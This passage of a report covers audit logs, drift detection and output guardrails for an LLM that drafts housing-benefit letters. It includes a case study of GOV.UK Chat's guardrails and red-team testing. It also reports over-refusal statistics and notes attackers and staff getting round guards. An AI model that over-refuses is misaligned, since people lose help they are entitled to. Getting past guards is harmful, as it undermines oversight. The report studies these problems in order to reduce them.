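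Colorado sets a longer period. From January 2027, organisations must keep records for at least three years after a decision if those records are reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Developers must keep records too, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for the system's name, version number and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. An organisation may be unable to answer if it didn't record which version it used for each decision.

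Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but they are late. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026, and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. Both were still under development in July, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one published standard that gives providers a legal presumption of compliance, and that standard covers quality management.

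An agency can still work from the drafts. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the international draft calls for logging in routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention, and for recording each error along with retries, fallbacks and escalation. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), requires continually reassessing which events to log.

### Keeping records without keeping everything

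A log detailed enough to settle an appeal also contains payslips, diagnoses and threats from landlords. The agency can reduce the danger by separating the data:

| Store | Contents | Who can read it | Example deletion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Case numbers, versions, scores, verdicts, staff numbers, hashes | Auditors and selected engineers | Six years after the decision |
| Evidence store | Documents, prompts, drafts, letters | Staff handling the case or its appeal | Three years after the decision or the end of any dispute |
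| Protected traits | Ethnicity, disability and other data for bias tests | A small testing team | As soon as the test and any correction are complete |

Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar split, in which the main log holds hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records under tighter control. They also propose logging every export of evidence so the agency can see who looked at what. The use of recorded review times needs separate limits, because managers could rank staff by speed.

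Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content and includes only a hash of it in the chain. When the retention period ends, software erases the content and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still verifies, and the decision and its outcome remain provable. The agency should mix a random secret into each hash and delete that secret with the content. Otherwise, someone could recover a deleted weekly income by hashing every plausible value and seeing which one matches.

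Deleting records too early can harm the people whom privacy law is meant to protect. In 2010, Britain's border agency destroyed landing cards that recorded when members of the Windrush generation had arrived from the Caribbean, citing the duty not to keep personal data longer than necessary. The government later tightened immigration checks, and long-settled residents had to prove their right to stay. A former Home Office employee told the *Guardian* in 2018 that staff had used the cards to confirm arrival dates, and that once the cards were gone they could only reply that they had no record. Some residents who could not prove their status lost jobs, homes and benefits. The Home Office replied that the cards showed only when people had arrived, not whether they had lived in Britain continuously since, but for many people the arrival date was one of the hardest facts to prove.

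The housing agency should keep each record for as long as someone could raise a dispute that the record would help settle. If the agency accepts late appeals for a year, the EU's six-month minimum is too short. Software should also suspend deletion automatically for any case with an open appeal, complaint or recall.

### Answering an appeal and finding everyone else

The supermarket worker appeals, writing that one of his payslips included £124.80 in back pay for work done the previous year, which the agency's rules exclude. The appeals officer opens page 5 and finds the back pay on its own line. The log shows that version 3.2 of the payslip reader copied only the total, so the model never received that line. The reviewer had added up the same totals in four minutes. Without the back pay, his income is (£1,484.80 − £124.80)/4, or £340 a week, which is below the limit. The officer approves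 the claim and backdates the payment.

Version 3.2 ran from 2 to 20 March and produced 30,000 drafts over 15 working days. Every entry in the audit trail records the version, so software can list those cases, search their payslips for back pay and find 310 files. The search has to include approvals because an inflated income can also reduce an award. At 12 minutes each, caseworkers can re-decide the 310 cases in 62 hours, compared with 6,000 hours to review all 30,000.

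Some employers may call back pay "arrears" or "adjustment", so staff also check a random sample of the other 29,690 files. Even if they find no errors in 300 files, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% by the rule of three, or about 297 more households. The agency may decide that this justifies a larger sample or a better search. It should write to every affected household, because most will not know they have anything to appeal.

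Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail shows the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another. In this case, the officer can confirm the cause by running the old and new payslip readers on page 5. A rise in refusals the day after a prompt change is much weaker evidence of cause, because the mix of applicants may also have changed.

### Spotting drift and stopping the system

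The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends using logs to detect drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or behaviour. The agency's checks normally flag 120 of 2,000 drafts a day, or 6%. The standard error is about 0.53 percentage points, so chance alone will rarely take the daily count below 88 or above 152. A fall below 88 needs as much attention as a rise above 152, since it may mean that a check has stopped working. Actual counts vary more than this calculation assumes, for instance if more handwritten files arrive on Mondays, so the agency should adjust the limits to its own history.

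Detecting slow changes requires data from longer periods. A rise from 6% to 7% is less than two standard errors on a single day, but more than four over a week of 10,000 drafts. The agency should also track the inputs, such as the share of payslips with a missing field. A payslip redesign would show up in the input data even if the checks passed every faulty letter.

The agency already stops showing recommendations when its estimated error rate or the approval gap between groups exceeds a set limit. Some findings from the log should stop the whole system without waiting for a meeting:

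- The hash chain fails verification, or its latest hash disagrees with the outside timestamp.
- The postal count exceeds the number of recorded releases.
- A draft comes from a model, prompt or check version that nobody has approved.

The release step can enforce the last condition on every letter by checking the recorded versions against a signed list. Ojewale and colleagues similarly propose requiring a recorded approval before a high-risk system goes live.

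Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, EU law will also require a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The agency will need the log so it can tell them which versions were running, since when, and how many households received a decision. It should practise with an invented fault and time how long staff take to stop the letters and produce these details.

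## Balancing safety against delay, cost and usability

Every check, log entry and review delays the answer to an application. Before removing any of them, the agency should measure how long each step takes, because automated checks usually account for very little of the delay.

### A time budget for one letter

The table shows how long one refusal letter might take. Waibl and colleagues measured the times for the two LLM checks, and the other times are assumptions.

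| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Model reads the file and writes the draft | 20 seconds |
| Exact rules, such as comparing amounts | 0.01 seconds |
| Small guard model (Qwen3Guard) | 0.13 seconds |
| General LLM as judge (GPT-5.2) | 1.12 seconds |
| Log entry | 0.05 seconds |
| Wait in the review queue | 2 hours |
| Human review | 12 minutes |

The guard and the judge add 1.25 seconds if they run in sequence and 1.12 seconds if they run in parallel, because then only the slower one delays the letter. Either way, they take up less than 0.02% of the total time, and human review and its queue take up nearly all of it.

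These timings will differ in another office. Waibl and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard themselves and left network time out of its figure, and they called GPT-5.2 from a single machine in the United States. A judge would also take longer to process several pages of a housing file.

Average check times can understate the delay from parallel checks, because each letter waits for the slowest check. If each of five checks independently takes more than two seconds on 1% of letters, about 4.9% of letters will wait more than two seconds. The agency should therefore base its time limits on the slowest few per cent of runs.

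These delays matter little in a caseworker's overnight batch. Even if software checks 2,000 letters one at a time, at 1.25 seconds each, it finishes in about 42 minutes, and nobody is waiting. In a live chat, the user has to wait for each answer. If a check fails and the model has to try again, the user also waits for the new draft to be written and checked.

The checks are also cheap. At the prices Waibl and colleagues measured, judging 2,000 letters would cost about $1.90 with GPT-5.2 and about $0.17 with Qwen3Guard, which together is less than the £8 cost of one 12-minute review. False alarms cost far more. Ministral, the cheapest of the leading guards, would cost about 3 cents a day, but its 6.9% false-positive rate would send about 131 of the day's 1,900 good letters to reviewers, at a cost of about £1,050. The agency should therefore pay for the more precise check on letters.

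### Checking an answer as it appears

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing each word as the model writes it. This makes the wait feel shorter, but a check that runs at the end can't block text the user has already read.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 400 tokens. A guard takes 0.13 seconds for each piece of text it checks:

| How the check runs | First words appear | Answer complete | What the check can stop |
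|---|---|---|---|
| On the whole answer, before release | 8.13 seconds | 8.13 seconds | The whole answer |
| On buffered chunks of 50 tokens | 1.13 seconds | 8.13 seconds | The failing chunk and everything after it |
| Alongside the stream, without a buffer | Almost at once | 8 seconds | Only words not yet shown |
| After release | Almost at once | 8 seconds | Nothing |

With buffered chunks, software holds back each chunk of the answer until it passes a check, while the model writes the next one. The user sees text seven seconds sooner, but a chunk that passes can still mislead without the next one. For example, a chunk might end after "You can claim if you work part-time" when the rest of the sentence is "unless your savings exceed the limit". Chunks should therefore end at the end of a sentence, and a check that compares an answer with the full guidance can still only run once the whole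 answer is written.

An unbuffered check can flag unsafe output early. The guard in *PGuard* reads the protected model's internal activity as the model writes. Of the unsafe responses it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text and 92.3% within the first fifth. It flagged the rest later, when the user could already have read a good part of the answer, so such a check is only a soft guardrail for text already on the screen.

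Checks after release are useful for counting errors and correcting them, but they can't prevent any. A refusal letter should never depend on them.

### Making checks faster

A cascade runs a fast check first and sends only some cases to a slower one. If the first check takes *t*₁, the second takes *t*₂ and a share *q* of cases reaches the second, the average time is *t*₁ + *qt*₂. The cascade is faster on average than running the second check on every case only if *t*₁ < (1 − *q*)*t*₂.

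That condition can fail even when the first check settles nearly every question. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) screened questions with a simple classifier on an ordinary processor and passed the uncertain ones to a 322-million-parameter model on an AI chip. The classifier settled 123 of 130 questions, yet the cascade took 41.63 milliseconds on average, compared with 21.77 for the larger model alone. The classifier took about 39 milliseconds and would have needed to take less than about 21 to save any time. The cascade did cut the AI chip's work by about 95%, which may matter more to an agency with few chips.

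A cascade that escalates only flagged cases is also limited because the second check can remove false alarms but cannot catch what the first one missed. *PGuard* describes a cascade in which the built-in guard flagged 0.215% of responses in a set of harmless traffic and a slower guard then reviewed only those. This reduced the share blocked to 0.056%, with about 99.8% fewer calls to the slower guard than if it had reviewed every response. An agency that wants to catch more bad drafts has to send some unflagged ones to the second check too.

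A guard can also save time by reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, as REALGUARD does. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a guard called CoLaGuard to replace a written analysis with six steps of internal calculation. They compared guards of 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip, using ten tests of harmful requests and responses:

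| Guard | Time per case | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning | 4.41 seconds | 83.8% |
| CoLaGuard | 0.34 seconds | 83.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, which gives only a verdict | 0.11 seconds | 75.6% |

CoLaGuard was 12.9 times as fast as GuardReasoner and about equally accurate. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, went further by processing all the internal steps in one pass. Their guard was 19.4 times as fast as the guard used to train it when handling one request at a time, but 10.9 times as fast when handling 50 at once, so the gain is likely to be smaller in a busy service. They tested it only on users' requests, not on model outputs. Like REALGUARD, it can write an explanation on demand, but that explanation may not give the real reason for its verdict.

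A check built into the software that runs the model avoids most of the computation that a second model would need. On a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, *PGuard* reduced the tokens produced per second by 0.8% to 2.3%. The tests ran eight requests at a time, with inputs of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and outputs of 512. Running a separate large guard raised the cost of the service to as much as 2.7 times the cost of the model alone. Like other probes, PGuard requires the agency to run the model itself and to train a new guard for each model.

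These gains matter in a chat, where four seconds is a long wait, but the agency has little reason to trade any accuracy for speed in an overnight letter.

### How false alarms add up

An agency rarely runs only one check, and each additional check can wrongly stop more good outputs. If *k* checks each have a false-positive rate of *f* and make their mistakes independently, together they stop a share of good outputs equal to 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*. Five checks at 2% each would stop 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of good outputs.

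| Checks at 2% each | Good outputs stopped | Out of 1,900 good drafts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 38 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 112 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 182 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 348 |

At 12 minutes each, 182 false alarms a day would take 36 hours to review. The agency's plan allows for only 50 false alarms a day, or about 2.6% of good drafts. To meet that limit, each of the five checks could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of good drafts.

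Checks often wrongly stop the same good letters, such as those that quote a threat, so the combined share stopped can be lower than the formula gives. If all five checks made exactly the same mistakes, together they would stop only 2% of good letters. The agency can measure the combined share by running every check on the same 1,000 good letters.

The agency should also count the good and bad letters that each check alone holds. Suppose that last month the fifth check alone held 300 good letters and two with errors. If the errors were misplaced commas, the agency should remove the check or turn it into a warning for the caseworker. If they were invented jobs that would have led to evictions, it should keep the check and work on its precision.

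### What people do when a guardrail stops them

Over-refusal means blocking an acceptable request or answer, and its frequency depends heavily on who is asking. In the *PGuard* tests, Qwen3Guard blocked 0.43% of harmless requests in one set and 13.02% in another, counting its middle verdict of "controversial" as unsafe. The corresponding rates for responses were 0.46% and 3.94%. An agency with a public chat may therefore block more acceptable conversations with its input check than with its output check.

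Harmless questions about the law are particularly easy to mistake for harmful ones. Chen tested a model on 238 harmless legal and compliance questions that contained alarming words, such as whether posting a radical slogan abroad is a crime. The model flagged 35.7% of them before it was trained on such questions, and only one of the 238 afterwards. A guardrail could likewise flag a housing applicant who asks "Is it fraud if I forgot to report a pay rise?", even though the agency wants to hear from her. The extra training also lowered accuracy on a general Chinese safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%. Adding general examples to the training data raised it to at least 64.1%.

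How the system refuses also affects people's reactions. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Answers that gave general information but left out actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The nine LLMs they examined rarely answered this way on their own. Participants' actual reasons for wanting the information made almost no difference to their reactions.

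A refusal can harm someone in distress. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who had used LLMs for mental health support and 21 professionals. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated example refusals at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07. Together, the two groups considered the short-term effects worse than the long-term ones. The sample was small and most of the examples came from online accounts of bad experiences, so the ratings don't describe a typical refusal. Still, an applicant who tells a chatbot that she will be homeless on Friday needs a phone number for help, even if her wording triggers the guard.

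People who are blocked may also reword their request and try again. Software should not treat a second attempt as proof of bad intent, because it could come from an honest applicant trying to be understood or an attacker trying to get past the guard.

Staff can also get around a guard by using outside tools. Suppose a guard withholds the summary of a 40-page file and the caseworker has an hour to finish it. She could paste the file into a public chatbot on her phone, which would send the applicant's payslips outside the agency and return a summary that hasn't gone through a grounding check, while the agency's log would show a successful block.

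Banning unapproved tools is necessary but doesn't help a caseworker finish the case. When the agency holds back a summary, it should give her something useful instead, such as an index of the file and the amounts that software extracted. It should also ask staff, without threatening discipline, how they handle cases without a summary. If they finish these cases as quickly as ones with a summary, the agency should find out how.

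### GOV.UK Chat: one check or several

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) had to make many of these choices for GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from government guidance. Red-team testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, had exposed problems that the team did not think it could fix with prompts. *Output guardrails*, its decision record of July 2024, compares three ways to check each answer, *Output guardrails* (2024) being one of a series that the team published:

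| Option | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| A separate LLM call for each rule | Transparent and flexible | Rate limits, more tokens, slower, more expensive |
| One LLM call for all the rules | Fewer calls and tokens, faster, cheaper | Less transparent, and a complex prompt may fail |
| A model trained for the task | Accurate and tailored | Running costs, retraining, a large training set |

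The team chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o after each answer. In tests, one call had shown good accuracy and used less time and fewer tokens, and the team had a deadline for a live pilot. The number of calls also mattered because OpenAI capped how many the service could make each minute, as *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024) explains.

The team also considered telling users which rule an answer had broken, but chose the same message for every failure because it was simpler and gives an attacker fewer clues. But an honest user can't tell from it whether to rephrase the question, remove a detail or phone someone. In the record, the team acknowledges that the messages would need more design work and calls for particular attention to false positives. It also accepts that some inappropriate answers could get through in a closed pilot, a risk that an agency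 sending refusal letters could not accept.

GDS has kept the single call but changed much of the system around it. *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from October 2025, describes a version that ran on Anthropic's Claude. Simple pattern matching first rejected any question containing a phone number, email address or card number, and the service showed an answer only after it had passed the output guardrails. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026, the output check returns the numbers of the rules an answer broke, so developers regain much of the transparency they gave up by combining the rules.

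Cost has become a weaker argument against separate checks since 2024. At the price Waibl and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, checking 15,000 answers would cost about $14 with one call each and $71 with five. Running the five calls in parallel would remove most of the extra delay. Separate checks would let an agency set a threshold for each rule and replace one check without retesting the others, which justifies the extra cost for refusal letters.

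Two public pilots tested the service. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 in an app. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports these results:

- Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance, and many of the others were incomplete.
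- The service answered 88% of the questions within its scope. After the web pilot, GDS had added clarifying questions for people whose wording was ambiguous.
- The guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to trick the service into a harmful or inappropriate answer, although nobody can count attempts that went unnoticed.
- In a follow-up survey, 73% found the service useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures appear to come from only 45 responses.

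Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users found this acceptable, but in a study of 144 people, satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster answers. Streaming also tested well, but GDS would have to redesign some of its guardrails to use it, because they check complete answers.

GDS opened the service to all users of its app in March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially in May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched that of the recent pilot, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). None of these results includes the guardrails' false-positive rate, which was singled out in the 2024 record. Guardrails may have blocked good answers to some of the 12% of questions that went unanswered.

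The service also began giving partial answers, instead of always giving either a full answer or none. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says these direct people to the closest available guidance when GOV.UK doesn't fully cover their question. GDS calls the balance between safety and natural conversation an "ongoing tension".

### When a check breaks

When a check crashes or times out, the system can either hold all outputs until the check works again (fail closed) or release them unchecked (fail open). A three-hour outage in an eight-hour day affects 750 of the agency's 2,000 drafts. Failing closed is clearly the better choice, because a three-hour delay to a letter will not cause anyone to lose their home.

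During a longer outage, holding approvals can do more harm than releasing them unchecked, because households go without their benefit payments. Suppose 5% of approvals are wrong, the checks would have caught 70% of those, and each wrongful approval costs £200. Releasing an approval unchecked then adds an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.7 × £200, or £7. If each day without the payment costs a household £10, the cost of holding an approval exceeds £7 after about 17 hours.

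For refusals, the same calculation gives £70, because a wrongful refusal costs £2,000. A delayed refusal usually does the applicant little harm, although she can't appeal until she has the letter. The agency should therefore keep holding refusals until the outage ends.

For approvals, having a caseworker decide from the file is better than either waiting or releasing unchecked drafts. It costs £8 a case, less than the cost of one day's delay. The agency can't do this for all 1,500 daily approvals, because that would take 300 hours, but it can start with households that face eviction or have no other income.

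Failing closed also has to work differently for a payment that is already running. If the checks fail on the day of a household's annual housing benefit review, a system that blocks everything might stop the rent. The payment system should keep paying under the last signed decision, without needing anything from the LLM, until a caseworker signs a new one.

The agency also needs a time limit for each check and a rule for what happens when a check exceeds it. The software might retry once, then switch to a second guard that has passed the same tests. The second guard should run on a different supplier's servers, or one fault could disable both. After several failures in a row, the software should alert an engineer and stop sending drafts to the broken check, because each draft would otherwise be held up until the time limit.

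### What to send instead

A fallback should be simpler than the system it replaces. The simplest is a fixed template that lawyers have approved and software fills in: "We received your application on 9 March. We have not made a decision yet. If you may lose your home in the next 14 days, call this number." It contains no text from the model, so it can go out even when every LLM check is down. The message must not suggest that the agency has refused the application, and the phone number has to reach someone who can act.

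When a chat blocks an answer, a link to the official guidance may be enough. If it isn't, a person can take over, but only if staff are available. A button that leads to a closed phone line would still leave the user without an answer. Some users of GOV.UK Chat wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, and GDS is still working on that handover.

The table gives starting settings for three uses in the housing agency. The agency should adjust them after a trial with real cases. It can accept more false alarms for refusal letters than for the other two uses because a caseworker already reads every refusal, so a flag adds a warning without adding a review.

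| | Live chat | File summary | Refusal letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for automated checks | 2 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Order of checks | Pattern matching first, then guards in parallel | Exact rules first, then a grounding check on every claim | Every check on every draft |
| Release | Complete sentences that have passed | The whole summary, after all checks | The whole letter, after all checks and a signature |
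| Limit on good outputs stopped | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| If the output fails | General information and a link, or a person | File index and extracted amounts | One new draft, then a caseworker writes the letter |
| If a check breaks | Fail closed, with a fixed message and phone number | Fail closed, and the caseworker works from the file | Fail closed, while existing payments continue |
| Checks after release | Random sample of conversations | Random sample and planted errors | Random sample and appeal results |
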